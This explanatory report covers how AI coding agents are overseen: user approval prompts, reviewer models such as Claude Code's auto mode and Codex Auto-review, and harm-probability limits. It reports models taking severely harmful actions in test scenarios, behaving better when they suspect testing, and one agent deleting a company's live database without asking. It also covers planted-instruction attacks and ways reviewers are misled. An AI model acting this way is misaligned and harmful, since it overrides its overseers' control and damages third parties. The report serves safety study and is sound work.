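Anthropic and AISI each built simulated security challenges to compare models. Anthropic counted runs with at least one severely harmful action, such as faking an identity or breaking into an outsider's system. AISI measured attempts to deliver malicious code to a target outside the task.

| Model | Severely harmful action (Anthropic) | Attempted delivery of malicious code (Järviniemi and colleagues) |
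|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 60% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 8% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 1% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0.3% |
| Opus 5.5 | not tested | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | not tested | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | not tested | 7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | not tested | 32% |

Mythos 5 did worst in both, and the Claude models released after it did much better. OpenAI's newer models did worse than its older ones. The absolute rates are a poor guide to ordinary use, because the challenges ran without the usual safeguards and the AI that ran Anthropic's scenarios tried to provoke bad behaviour.

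A low rate also doesn't prove that a model estimates harm well. When GPT-5.5 held back, it mostly cited practical obstacles in its reasoning, not harm or the limits of the task. The newer Claude models more often suspected that their alignment was being tested, which may have made them behave better. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore could not tell how much of the improvement would carry over to real work. In Anthropic's scenarios, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did severe harm only after concluding that their surroundings were fake. They were right, but Mythos 5 had been just as willing to conclude this on the real internet.

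Part of the difference between models probably comes from a training choice Anthropic made. It trained one version of Mythos 5 partly on tasks with a legitimate obstacle, where the model earned a reward only for accepting failure. It trained a second version without these tasks and penalized it for asking unnecessary questions. Employees found the second version much more usable, and it scored only slightly worse on alignment tests, so Anthropic released it. The company now thinks dropping the tasks was a mistake. In a later experiment, a version trained on more of them averaged about 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, compared with 4.1 for the released model.

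An operator who lets an agent estimate the harm therefore also relies on how the agent's developer balanced caution against convenience. Customers notice when an agent asks too many questions, and they can switch to another one. The security firm whose database Mythos 5 entered had no say in that balance.

Failures this severe seem to be rare. Anthropic searched about 481 million records, mostly from its own testing and training, and found no others as serious as the four incidents, which involved seven runs. But the search relied on AI to review the 9.2 million records that showed signs of internet access, and Anthropic was investigating its own product. Anthropic has given METR, an independent evaluator, wide access to records and staff for a separate investigation, and AISI is also sharing its transcripts with METR.

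## Approval by the operator or user

An operator that does not trust the agent's estimate can supply its own. It can approve each action, approve a plan before the work starts, or write rules in advance. Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for writing and running software, offers all three. According to Anthropic's documentation, Manual mode asks the user before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. In plan mode, the agent explores the files and writes a proposal, and normally cannot edit anything until the user accepts the proposal. The user can then check each edit or have a reviewer model check the rest of the work. Rules can allow an action, forbid it or require the agent to ask, and the operator can list the servers and repositories it trusts.

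OpenAI (2026) describes similar rules for its own employees' use of Codex, its coding agent. Administrators confine the agent to a sandbox, which limits where it can write files and whether it can reach the network. They also list the websites it may and may not contact, and the agent needs approval to contact unfamiliar ones. Users can approve an action outside the sandbox once or for the rest of the session, along with others of its type, but they cannot override the administrators' requirements.

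Unlike a rule, which sets a threshold for a whole class of actions before anyone knows the details, clicking "approve" authorises a single action, and the user doesn't have to state their estimate of the harm or the weight they gave it. If the user lets the agent delete an old folder, nobody can tell afterwards whether the user thought a loss was unlikely, thought it would not matter, or never considered it. Nobody can check whether the estimate was well calibrated either, since the user never stated a probability.

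### What the operator knows

The operator often knows what data are worth when the agent can only guess. The agent can see that nobody has opened a folder for years, but the user may know that the company expects a lawsuit about the files in it. Software practitioners use this kind of knowledge. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 practitioners and surveyed 115 more. Of the 107 who answered the questions on permissions, 67% were less likely to grant a request that did not fit the task, and 82% were more likely to grant a request in a controlled environment. One interviewee was wary of deletions and kept backups so that mistakes could be undone.

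The user is also the best authority on what they meant, so asking them would settle whether they had agreed to an action. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* examines dangerous actions that the company's reviewer model had wrongly allowed. In most of them, the reviewer identified the danger but treated the user as having agreed to it. For example, a user who asked the agent to "clean up" a set of changes had not agreed to let it overwrite the project's shared history.

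The operator can also consent to its own losses. A company may prefer to risk its test database and finish a day earlier, even if an outsider would call that reckless. And the operator can be held responsible when things go wrong, because it chose the agent, gave it access and gains from its work. But the first two advantages depend on the user thinking about the action before approving it.

### The 1,053-tester study

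Before making the reviewer model the default in Claude Code, Anthropic tested whether people would approve a dangerous command. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the study, in which 1,053 paid professional testers, hired through a research vendor, worked on coding tasks in an environment set up for the study. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command never ran. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour the study was measuring.

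Testers refused 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%), and the reviewer model blocked 937 of them (89%). Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The reviewer's rate did not change with session length.

The reviewer blocked 800 commands that testers approved. Testers refused only six (about 5%) of the 116 commands that the reviewer missed. They would have refused about 16 if their mistakes had been unrelated to the reviewer's. The testers seem to have caught mainly commands that the reviewer also caught, so requiring approval from both would have raised detection only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

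Anthropic was studying its own product and published the results to support a change to it. The testers also had nothing of their own to lose, and a developer guarding a live customer database would presumably check more carefully. But knowing they were being evaluated may have made the testers more careful than usual. The fall from 17% to 5% may partly reflect who reached the fiftieth prompt, since people who click quickly get through more prompts. The comparison also leaves out harmless commands, so it doesn't show how much useful work either side would have blocked. These weaknesses would have to be very large to account for a gap of 75 percentage points.

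Anthropic also had a model grade the harm in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the reviewer. But Anthropic did not assign users to a mode at random, and those who kept manual approval may have been doing riskier work.

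Anthropic's earlier post said the automated reviewer was arguably a step backwards for anyone who carefully checks every action, and the company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure themselves. This advice is easier to follow if such changes are rare, since testers did best when they had seen few prompts. But even then they missed about five in six dangerous commands. The programmer Simon Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, agreed that constant requests for approval do not produce safe behaviour. He also noted that the reviewer missed 11% of the dangerous commands, and wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's separate claims about resisting planted instructions.

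### Approval as a habit

In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Most of the prompts are probably harmless, so the figure alone does not show that users are careless. Their efforts to avoid the prompts are more revealing. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule allowing some shell commands to run without a prompt. Many of these rules were very broad. For example, a rule that allows any Python program allows almost anything, because a Python program can delete files or send them elsewhere. About 62% of users had turned off permission checks at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off.

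Salerno and colleagues found a similar pattern outside Anthropic. In their survey, which allowed more than one answer, about 48% of respondents said they read permission requests carefully, 34% said they skimmed them and 21% said they approved by default. A third admitted they had become less careful over time, and the true share is probably higher. Salerno and colleagues warn developers not to treat repeated approvals as a stable preference, because the user may only be tired.

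Review records also provide evidence that does not depend on self-reports. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code that agents had submitted to public software projects. The overall approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second half. Comments on specific lines fell by 22% from the first tenth of their reviews to the last. The proposed changes did not get smaller, and approval of code written by people fell over the same months. Yu and colleagues could not rule out that the agents had improved, which would have made approving more of their code reasonable. But reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to cut their comments most, which fits habit at least as well as justified trust.

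Asking a user to approve more actions can make the outcome worse if the user's attention runs out. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) reaches this conclusion using a model of a tiring reviewer, not human subjects. A rough calculation with Anthropic's figures shows how it could happen. Suppose an agent takes 100 actions and one late in the session is dangerous. A user who has to approve all 100 has about a 5% chance of refusing the dangerous one. Now suppose a filter sends the user only 20 actions, with an 89% chance of including the dangerous one. If the user has a 17% chance of refusing it when it is included, the overall chance of refusal is about 15%, though the user would still usually approve it.

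*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that both Anthropic and the AI company Perplexity regard approval fatigue as a core weakness, and that Google DeepMind expects attackers to induce it deliberately. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that some experienced users approve fewer steps individually but interrupt the agent more often when something looks wrong. Interrupting works for slow mistakes, but it can't prevent a deletion that finishes before anyone can react.

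### Plans and standing rules

Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposes, compared with 3% of its requests for permission to take a single action. A plan arrives once, at a natural pause, and describes the work in terms of what the user wants. It is also easy to change. Rejecting a plan can mean asking for a different approach, so the figures do not show that people are 13 times better at spotting danger in a plan.

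Plan approval would have been well timed in the Mythos 5 incident, when the agent still readily admitted that real systems might be at risk. But a plan cannot cover what the agent discovers later, and a user who accepts one may leave all the remaining decisions to software. Participants in *When Should Users Check?* (2025) wanted some checkpoints during a task instead of a single check at the end, though one said that checking every step would be more trouble than doing the work. They were content with fewer checkpoints when the agent was accurate.

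Users who write rules in advance should avoid fatigue, because they make each decision once and with a clear head. Yan (2026) tested this in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* with 113 people who did not work in software. Each supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of these, such as buying a lounge pass or reading private messages, went beyond the assigned task. One group was asked to approve every action, and another saw only those a reviewer model referred to them. The third began by writing rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data.

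| Arrangement | Unrequested actions blocked | Prompts per person | Total time per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of every action | 59.6% | 18.0 | 142 seconds |
| Reviewer model, then the user | 53.9% | 10.0 | 120 seconds |
| Rules in advance | 39.6% | 10.9 | 129 seconds |

The rules gave the weakest protection, mainly because people avoided making decisions in advance. They chose "ask me" for 114 of the 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. When the agent asked, they approved 67% of the unrequested actions, compared with 40% in the group asked to approve every action. Perhaps having written rules made them feel safer, but Yan also added some participants to the rules group later, without random assignment. In the group with a reviewer model, the model referred all seven unrequested actions to the user, so users themselves approved the 46% that ran. People in all three groups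 reported a high sense of control.

Participants asked to approve each action did much better than the testers in Anthropic's study. They faced only 18 prompts, all in plain language, and more than a third of the actions were out of bounds. This gave them much more reason to keep checking than someone who sees one dangerous command among hundreds of routine ones.

### What an approval request should show

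An attentive user also needs to understand the request. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, studied 290 public reports of agents misusing files or of flaws that could let them do so. Failures of user review contributed to 105 of the reports. In 80, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative (some reports involved both). Uninformative prompts typically showed a command but not its effect. A request to run a setup script looks routine, yet approving it lets the agent run whatever the script contains. Public reports over-represent dramatic failures, so these numbers don't show how common each problem is.

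Zhong and colleagues propose letting the agent work on a provisional version of the files. The user then sees which files have changed and decides whether to keep the changes, so they can judge what a command did instead of guessing what it will do. This also makes many mistakes reversible, whereas 40% of the losses with a known outcome in their reports were permanent. It cannot undo the sending of a password to a stranger, so access to secrets still needs approval beforehand.

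*Shall We Approve?* (2026) tested whether showing an AI approver the effects of a command before it takes hold reduces harm. Harm occurred in 4% to 27% of cases without that evidence, depending on how the test packaged the dangerous command, and in 4% to 15% with it. The result may not carry over to people, who have less patience for long lists of changes. A request for approval may also need to cover more than one step. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) argues that approvers should see the cumulative consequences of an agent's actions. For example, reading a customer list and sending an email may each be harmless, but emailing the list to an outsider is not.

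A clearer display may not make people more accurate when they review an agent's work. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), participants missed small but important errors in an agent's record of its work. A new display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped them find errors faster and made them more confident, but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy. An operator that judged the display by its staff's confidence would have considered it a success.

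### The PocketOS deletion

In April 2026, an AI agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a company that makes software for car rental businesses. *An AI agent deleted a company's entire database in 9 seconds* (Farrant, 2026) reports that the coding agent Cursor, running on Claude Opus 4.6, had a problem with its login details during a routine task and decided to fix it by deleting the database, without asking for confirmation. Rental companies lost access to bookings and customer records during an outage of more than 30 hours. Two days after the deletion, PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, confirmed that the data had been recovered.

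The agent had found a token, a kind of password for software, on the user's computer. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab gives the version of events from Railway, the cloud provider that hosted the database. The token gave access to everything in the customer's Railway account. A person who deleted a database through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, but when a program sent the same instruction directly, Railway deleted the database immediately, with no way to undo it.

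Nobody at PocketOS had assessed this risk. Crane says in heise online's *AI agent deletes data* that the company created the token to manage web addresses and had no idea that it could delete live data. Railway had evidently considered that people might delete data by accident, since it gave them 48 hours to undo a deletion, but it treated any program with a valid token as having permission. Only the agent was left to consider this particular deletion, and it later wrote that it should have asked first or found a non-destructive solution.

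A permission prompt might have saved the database, but the user would have found it hard to judge. The command contained the word "delete" and identified its target only by a string of letters and digits. A user who thought the target was test data could have approved the deletion in good faith. Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to deletions by programs, which helps even when the agent and the user both misjudge the risk.

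### Whose losses the operator can accept

The car rental companies had no chance to refuse the deletion. Even if Crane had seen a clear prompt and approved it, he could have accepted the risk of an outage for PocketOS, but not the risk that a rental company would be unable to find its bookings. Customers can agree to some risks in a contract, but strangers whose details are in a database usually haven't agreed to any.

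Closer attention from the person approving the action does not solve this problem. In the file example, even an attentive user who predicted the harm perfectly could approve the deletion on the operator's behalf, because customers bear most of the loss.

People may not notice when they are consenting for someone else. Two of the unrequested actions in Yan's study were reading the user's bank transactions and reading the user's private messages. The bank records mainly concern the user, while the messages also expose whoever wrote them. In the group that had to approve or reject every action, 12 of 34 people allowed the first action, and the same number allowed the second. Yan did not design the study to test this, and the numbers are small, but participants did not appear more careful with other people's privacy than with their own.

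Current tools let the user make the final decision. Claude Code's reviewer model, for example, blocks commands that would affect other people's jobs on a shared computer cluster. The user can lift many such blocks by naming the action and its target. To get past the most serious blocks, the user can leave the reviewer's mode or run the command by hand. This makes sense when the user has rights over everything at stake, but the software cannot always determine whether the user does.

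*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends that the person who oversees an agent not benefit when its output is approved. A company could send risky actions for approval to an employee with no stake in the project's deadline. That employee would have less reason to hurry, but would still work for the company that keeps the savings.

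## Review by a separate model

A company that cannot rely on its staff to check every action can have a second AI model do it. Fatigue does not affect the reviewer model, and in Anthropic's comparison it blocked far more of the dangerous commands than human testers did. Anthropic introduced a reviewer for Claude Code, called auto mode, in March 2026. OpenAI released a similar feature for Codex, called Auto-review, the following month.

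### How auto mode works

Many of Claude Code's actions never reach the reviewer. In the design Anthropic described at launch, ordinary software approves actions that only read or search, edits to files inside the project, and anything a narrow user rule allows. The reviewer checks the rest, including shell commands, web requests and changes to files outside the project. Auto mode suspends very broad rules, such as one that allows any Python program, because they would let the most dangerous commands skip review.

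The reviewer works in two stages. It first gives a yes-or-no verdict without reasoning, under instructions to block when in doubt. If it blocks, it reviews the same material again, this time reasoning before it decides. This saves computation because most actions pass the first stage.

The reviewer must work out what the action would really do and whether the user authorised it. It checks the action against more than 20 rules about what to block, then against a list of exceptions, and then against what the user has said. Anything the agent chose to do on its own counts as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. In one of Anthropic's examples, a user says "cancel my job" and the agent tries to delete the job with the most similar name. The reviewer should block this because the job may belong to someone else.

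After a refusal, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer way and not try to get around the block. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. At launch, a session with no user present ended at that point. According to Anthropic's current documentation, the agent keeps working in such a session, but the blocked action still does not run.

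### How Auto-review works

OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes a feature in which a second Codex agent, instead of the user, reviews Codex's requests to go beyond its sandbox. Codex can do whatever the sandbox permits without any review.

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's own use, 9,280 of which stayed inside the sandbox. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and refused seven. The agent found a safer way to continue after four of the refusals and stopped to ask the user after the other three.

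The reviewer judges how risky a request is and how clearly the user authorised it. Under OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, low-risk and medium-risk actions can go ahead if the operator's policy allows them. High-risk actions also need sufficient authorisation from the user. The reviewer refuses critical-risk actions. If the review fails for technical reasons, the action does not run.

Codex interrupts the agent after three refusals in a row, or ten in the last 50 reviews. The user can approve one retry of a refused action, but the reviewer also checks the retry and can refuse it again if the policy does not let users override the rule.

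The two designs could treat the file example differently if the old folder is inside the agent's workspace. Claude Code would send the reviewer any shell command that deletes the folder, and the reviewer's default rules block the irreversible destruction of files that existed before the session. Codex's sandbox limits where an agent can do damage, regardless of how valuable the files there are. It normally lets commands change files in the workspace, so the deletion would probably go ahead without a review.

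### What the reviewer can read

Anthropic built auto mode's reviewer to see the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or tool results. If the reviewer saw the explanations, the agent might persuade it, for example by claiming that the user had implicitly approved a deletion. Anthropic's monitor had this weakness in the Mythos 5 incident. Tool results can contain text from strangers, including an attacker's instructions.

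Anthropic also tested the reviewer with other inputs. When it was given the agent's messages and the tool results as well, it did worse on a test set of cases where agents went beyond what the user wanted. It missed the fewest dangerous actions when it was given only the agent's actions, but it then blocked things users had plainly asked for.

Hiding the tool results may withhold facts the reviewer needs. If the agent cancels job "abc123" and the user never mentioned that ID, the reviewer cannot tell whether the agent looked it up or made it up. In the Mythos 5 incident, much of the evidence that the systems were real was in the tool results, which this design would have hidden.

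Anthropic later gave the reviewer context that does not depend on the agent's own account. Before a command that could discard unsaved changes to code, Claude Code itself checks whether there are any and tells the reviewer. It also checks whether code is going to a public or a private repository, since a command that is routine for a private repository can leak code if the repository is public. The reviewer can read the project's standing instructions, and operators can attach notes to tool results. Sometimes the reviewer requires missing information before it allows a command. For example, if a command deletes whatever a placeholder refers to and the reviewer cannot see the placeholder's value, it blocks the command until the user names the exact path or the agent writes it out.

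OpenAI's reviewer gets more of the session, including the agent's visible messages and the relevant tool results, but not the agent's hidden reasoning. It can also look up missing information, although it rarely does. It might therefore be able to find out who owns job "abc123", but it is more exposed to the agent's claims and to text from strangers.

Trębacz and colleagues report that testers found ways to mislead the reviewer, and they do not expect such systems to offer firm guarantees. They also warn that Auto-review does not defend against an agent that hides its intentions. Such an agent could make a harmful request look innocent, or do damage inside the sandbox, where no reviewer would see it.

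### Error rates

Both companies published test results when they launched their reviewers.

| Reviewer | Cases | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Auto mode, March 2026 | 10,000 real actions from Anthropic employees' sessions | Blocked 0.4% of harmless actions |
| Auto mode | 52 real cases of overreach | Missed 17% |
| Auto mode | 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data to outsiders | Missed 5.7% |
| Auto-review, April 2026 | A sample of real requests that OpenAI's users had approved | Approved 99.1% |
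| Auto-review | Synthetic cases of overreach | Caught 90.3% |

The 17% is about nine of the 52 cases, and with a sample that small, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The cases also came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards, so they exclude any overreach that nobody noticed.

The false alarm rate is low partly because Anthropic accepted more misses. The first stage alone missed 6.6% of the real overreach but blocked 8.5% of harmless actions. Adding the second stage cut false alarms by a factor of about 20 but raised misses to 17%. Deciding how many more dangerous actions to accept in exchange for fewer interruptions is a value judgment, and Anthropic made it for every operator who keeps the default.

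OpenAI's 99.1% is the share of user-approved requests that the reviewer also approved. Since people often approve requests without reading them, the reviewer may have been right to refuse some of the other 0.9%, and some of its approvals may have been mistakes. The 90.3% comes from invented cases of unintended data transfers, weakened security and irreversible operations. OpenAI and Anthropic used different cases, so these figures don't show that OpenAI's reviewer is better than Anthropic's.

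Some apparent errors are disagreements about severity. Auto-review caught 99.3% of synthetic attacks that used planted instructions to run hostile code or send out data. The figure fell to 90.2% when the researchers included destructive deletions and tampering with data. According to Trębacz and colleagues, the reviewer let most of the missed cases through because it rated them as not serious enough to block, and the researchers often agreed with those ratings.

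Anthropic later had Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, insert synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. Apollo shared some of the successful attacks, and Anthropic responded mainly by giving the reviewer more context about the systems it was protecting. Apollo then tested the reviewer again, including on attacks Anthropic had never seen. Of the unseen attacks, the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Across all the attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. This is good evidence that missing facts had caused many of the errors, but it doesn't show the miss rate in ordinary use, because the attacks were more malicious than anything Anthropic expects from Claude unprompted.

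Tests of a complete product can also make the reviewer look effective when the agent resisted the attacks on its own. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test 72 attacks with planted instructions, ten times each. None succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, but only 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models with no reviewer, so auto mode had almost nothing left to catch. With OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the success rate fell from 19% with full access to about 6% in Auto-review mode, which also includes the sandbox. OpenAI has since released a new version of Auto-review, so its current rate may differ.

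### Mistakes about consent

In most of the missed cases that Anthropic examined, auto mode's reviewer identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to the action. It sometimes treated a vague request, or the user's approval of a similar action earlier in the session, as consent. To avoid these errors, the reviewer needed a stricter standard for what the user had authorised, not a better forecast of the damage. But Anthropic found no change to the reviewer's instructions whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

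Consent is particularly easy to misread when one agent gives work to another. The second agent receives its instructions where a user's message normally appears, so everything it does can look authorised. Auto mode therefore checks the task when the first agent hands it over, while it is still possible to see whether the user asked for it. It also reviews the second agent's actions when the work comes back, but then it only adds a warning.

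Anthropic's current rules define consent narrowly. Telling the agent "you can force-push", which means it may overwrite shared history, does not lift the block unless the user also names the branch, and the approval normally covers only one action. If the user says "wait until I review before deploying", the restriction stays until the user removes it, even if the agent believes the condition has been met. But the reviewer finds such restrictions by rereading the conversation, so it can lose one when the software shortens a long session. Anthropic recommends a fixed rule for anything that must never happen.

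These rules make approval more specific, but a user who names the branch may still not know whose work the command will destroy.

### How independent the reviewer is

A separate reviewer avoids some of the agent's biases even when both use the same model. Trębacz and colleagues point out that developers optimise the main agent to finish tasks, which pushes it to treat a refusal as another obstacle, while the reviewer only has to decide whether an action should run. The reviewer also judges the action outside the conversation that produced it, and Khullar and colleagues found that models were lenient on their own work when they judged it within the same conversation.

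But the reviewer may still miss the same dangers as the agent. Auto mode normally uses Claude Sonnet 5 to review other Claude models, and OpenAI launched Auto-review with GPT-5.4 Thinking. Suppose a reviewer misses 10% of the dangerous actions in a test. If its mistakes are unrelated to the agent's, it will also miss about 10 of every 100 dangerous actions that the agent wrongly considers safe. If the same things tend to fool both models, it might miss 50. Only a test on the agent's own mistakes can show which estimate is closer, so Anthropic's 52 real cases are more informative than a sample that small would usually be.

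Models tend to make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared how 71 models answered about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, while picking wrong answers at random would have produced 33% agreement. Models from the same company agreed somewhat more. Pairs of more accurate models also had more similar errors, even after the researchers allowed for shared developers. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found the same trend, and the difficulty of the questions did not seem to explain it.

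Those were exam questions, but newer evidence from programming also suggests that models tend to fail on the same tasks. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026) tested ten coding agents on 280 chains of 20 requests each, drawn from 140 software projects. On the first attempt, 16% of the chains were completed by all ten agents and another 16% by none. The researchers would have expected fewer than one chain of either kind if the agents' failures had been independent.

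They then had each model review 2,180 pieces of code, half of them faulty, without knowing who had written them. The models were right 53% of the time on average, barely better than guessing. The Claude, GLM and Kimi models accepted 77% to 95% of the faulty code, while the three OpenAI models rejected 41% to 58% of the correct code. Permission reviewers should do better, and their published results suggest they do, because a dangerous command is often easier to recognise than a subtle programming error. The study is more relevant to harm that depends on a hidden fault, such as a clean-up script that deletes the wrong customer records.

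Using models from different companies helps only partly. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites an experiment by Ron and colleagues in which a majority vote among three AI-written versions of a program cut the average number of failures from about 387 to 131. It also warns that companies train their models on overlapping data and sometimes build on the same base models, so different brand names are weak evidence of independence. An operator would have to measure how often the agent and the reviewer fail on the same cases, and measure it again after each update.

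In some products, the reviewer can already come from a different developer than the agent. Cursor, whose agent deleted PocketOS's database, made its own reviewer the recommended default in May 2026. According to Cursor's *Run Modes*, the reviewer uses Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, with Anthropic's Claude Haiku as a backup. It can open files before deciding, because a command that runs a script reveals little about what the script does. In *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, Gomes and McPeak say Cursor tuned the reviewer with 6,122 labelled examples from its own developers' sessions and with synthetic dangerous cases. Cursor ran cases repeatedly, and when the verdict kept changing, the cause was usually an unclear instruction. The reviewer blocks about 4% of the actions it sees, and about 7% of chats have at least one interruption. Gomes and McPeak do not report how often it allows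 actions it should block.

Google limits the information its reviewer receives even more strictly than Anthropic does. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes a separate Gemini model that receives only a summary of the proposed action's details and no raw web content. It mainly checks whether the action serves the user's goal. This check protects the user from a hijacked agent but does little to protect third parties, since an action can serve the user's goal and still harm someone else. Chrome separately tries to get the user's permission before purchases, messages and other consequential actions.

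The companies that build these reviewers also benefit from few interruptions. Trębacz and colleagues report that Codex stops for human approval about 200 times less often with Auto-review. Anthropic advertises that business customers who use auto mode submit about 25% more code changes. Auto mode encourages the agent to keep working without asking clarifying questions, although a question might have revealed that the user did not want the action. This interest does not always conflict with safety, because people who get too many prompts often turn off the checks. But a developer hears from users about unnecessary refusals sooner than from a stranger whose data an agent has exposed.

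Operators can also tell auto mode which systems to trust and add exceptions to its rules, and companies that use Codex can replace part of the reviewer's policy. These changes often add useful local knowledge, and they can make the rules stricter. But a reviewer that follows the operator's policy perfectly will repeat any disregard for third parties in that policy. Adding more reviewers would not help. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* notes the same problem in groups of models that all check work against a specification they did not write.

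### Categories of danger

These reviewers mostly classify actions by type of danger and check whether the user has consented. They do not multiply the probability of harm by its size and compare the result with the benefit. In the file example, auto mode's default rules would block the deletion whether the chance of losing a needed file was 0.01% or 10%. If the user had named the folder and approved its deletion, the reviewer would normally allow the deletion at either probability.

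Categories are practical because a reviewer can often tell that a deletion is irreversible even when it cannot estimate the value of the files well, and because users can learn what a rule will block. But a verdict of "high risk" cannot be checked for calibration as a probability can, and the boundary between "high" and "critical" already reflects someone's view of how much harm is acceptable.

Asking the reviewer for a probability would make its estimates easier to test, but the operator would need to leave the decision policy out of the question. In *When Policies Change Probabilities* (2026), four models estimated the risk that code would fail. The researchers then changed the instructions to treat one type of error as ten times worse than the other, with a matching decision threshold. This should have affected only the decision, but the reported probabilities moved by an average of 14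 to 17 percentage points and became less accurate overall. For three of the four models, the movement was larger than the normal variation between repeated answers. Its direction was inconsistent, so the operator could not simply correct for it.

An operator can avoid this by asking the reviewer only for the probability and having ordinary software apply the threshold. In the file example, the reviewer would report 3% without knowing the threshold, and the software would stop the deletion because 3% exceeds 0.75%.

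## Limits on the estimated probability of harm

A reviewer that reports only a probability may still have reasons to report a low one, and a single number can hide deep uncertainty about the situation. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his collaborators propose a separate predictor, with no goals of its own, that would estimate the probability that an action causes harm. Software would veto the action if the estimate exceeded a limit. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) works out the mathematics.

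### Average and cautious estimates

In this approach, a theory is a full account of how the world produces what the predictor observes, including how likely harm is after each action. The predictor gives every theory a starting probability, called its prior. As data arrive, it raises the probability of theories that made the data likely and lowers the probability of the others. Harm is an event that either happens or does not, such as someone losing a file they need. The limit is a threshold on the probability of harm.

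To estimate the probability of harm, Bengio and colleagues look for a theory that is both pessimistic and plausible. The obvious alternative is to average over the theories, weighted by their probabilities. They compare this to a vote in a committee of wise people, one of whom has the correct theory, though nobody knows which. If that member is in the minority, the committee can approve a dangerous action. Relying on the most pessimistic theory would be safe, but it would rule out almost every action, because almost any action looks disastrous under some far-fetched theory.

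Suppose an agent wants to delete an old folder and the limit on the estimated probability of harm is 5%. One theory, with probability 0.9, is that the folder is abandoned, which puts the chance of harm at 0.1%. The other, with probability 0.1, is that the legal department is keeping it for a lawsuit, which puts the chance at 30%. The weighted average is 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 30% = 3.09%, so the deletion passes.

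The cautious method multiplies each theory's probability by its chance of harm, which gives 0.0009 for the first theory and 0.03 for the second. It then uses the chance of harm from the theory with the larger product. Here that is the second theory's 30%, so the deletion fails.

The average is correct if the two theories' probabilities are right. In that case, 100 such deletions would cause about three losses, and refusing them all would block about 97 harmless ones. Caution is more valuable when those probabilities may be wrong. The gap between 3.09% and 30% also shows that more information would help, and asking the legal department would probably settle the matter. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) suggests a rule under which the system goes ahead, abstains or defers the decision, depending on the upper end of a range of harm estimates.

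### What the proofs guarantee

The first guarantee assumes that the observations are independent and come from a source that does not change. It also assumes that the true theory is on a countable list of candidates and has a prior above zero. With enough data, the true theory then becomes the most probable and stays so. Another theory can have a larger product only by predicting a higher probability of harm, so the cautious estimate is at least as high as the true probability. The proof does not establish how much data is enough.

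An agent's observations are not independent, because its actions affect what it sees next. A second method allows for this. It ranks the theories by probability and keeps each theory whose probability is at least a fraction α of the total for that theory and all those ranked above it. The estimate is the highest chance of harm among the kept theories. In the folder example, the lawsuit theory's fraction is 0.1, so it is kept only if α is 0.1 or less. At an α of 0.2, only the abandoned-folder theory remains and the estimate falls to 0.1%, which is far less cautious than the average.

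The guarantee holds if α is smaller than the true theory's prior multiplied by an acceptable probability of failure. If the true theory had a prior of one in 1,000 and the operator accepted a 5% chance of failure, α would have to be below 0.00005, or one in 20,000. There would then be a 95% chance that the estimate never fell below the true probability of harm, for any action at any time. But any theory with a probability of at least one in 20,000 could block an action. In practice, nobody knows the true theory's prior, and the guarantee does not apply if the true theory is missing from the list.

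A low α also helps when one theory describes when harm happens and another describes when someone records it. The two theories make the same predictions until the recording fails, so data cannot separate them beforehand. A predictor with a low enough α keeps both. If tampering with the records is harm under the first theory, the predictor can flag the risk before an agent deletes the logs.

### The exploding slot machine

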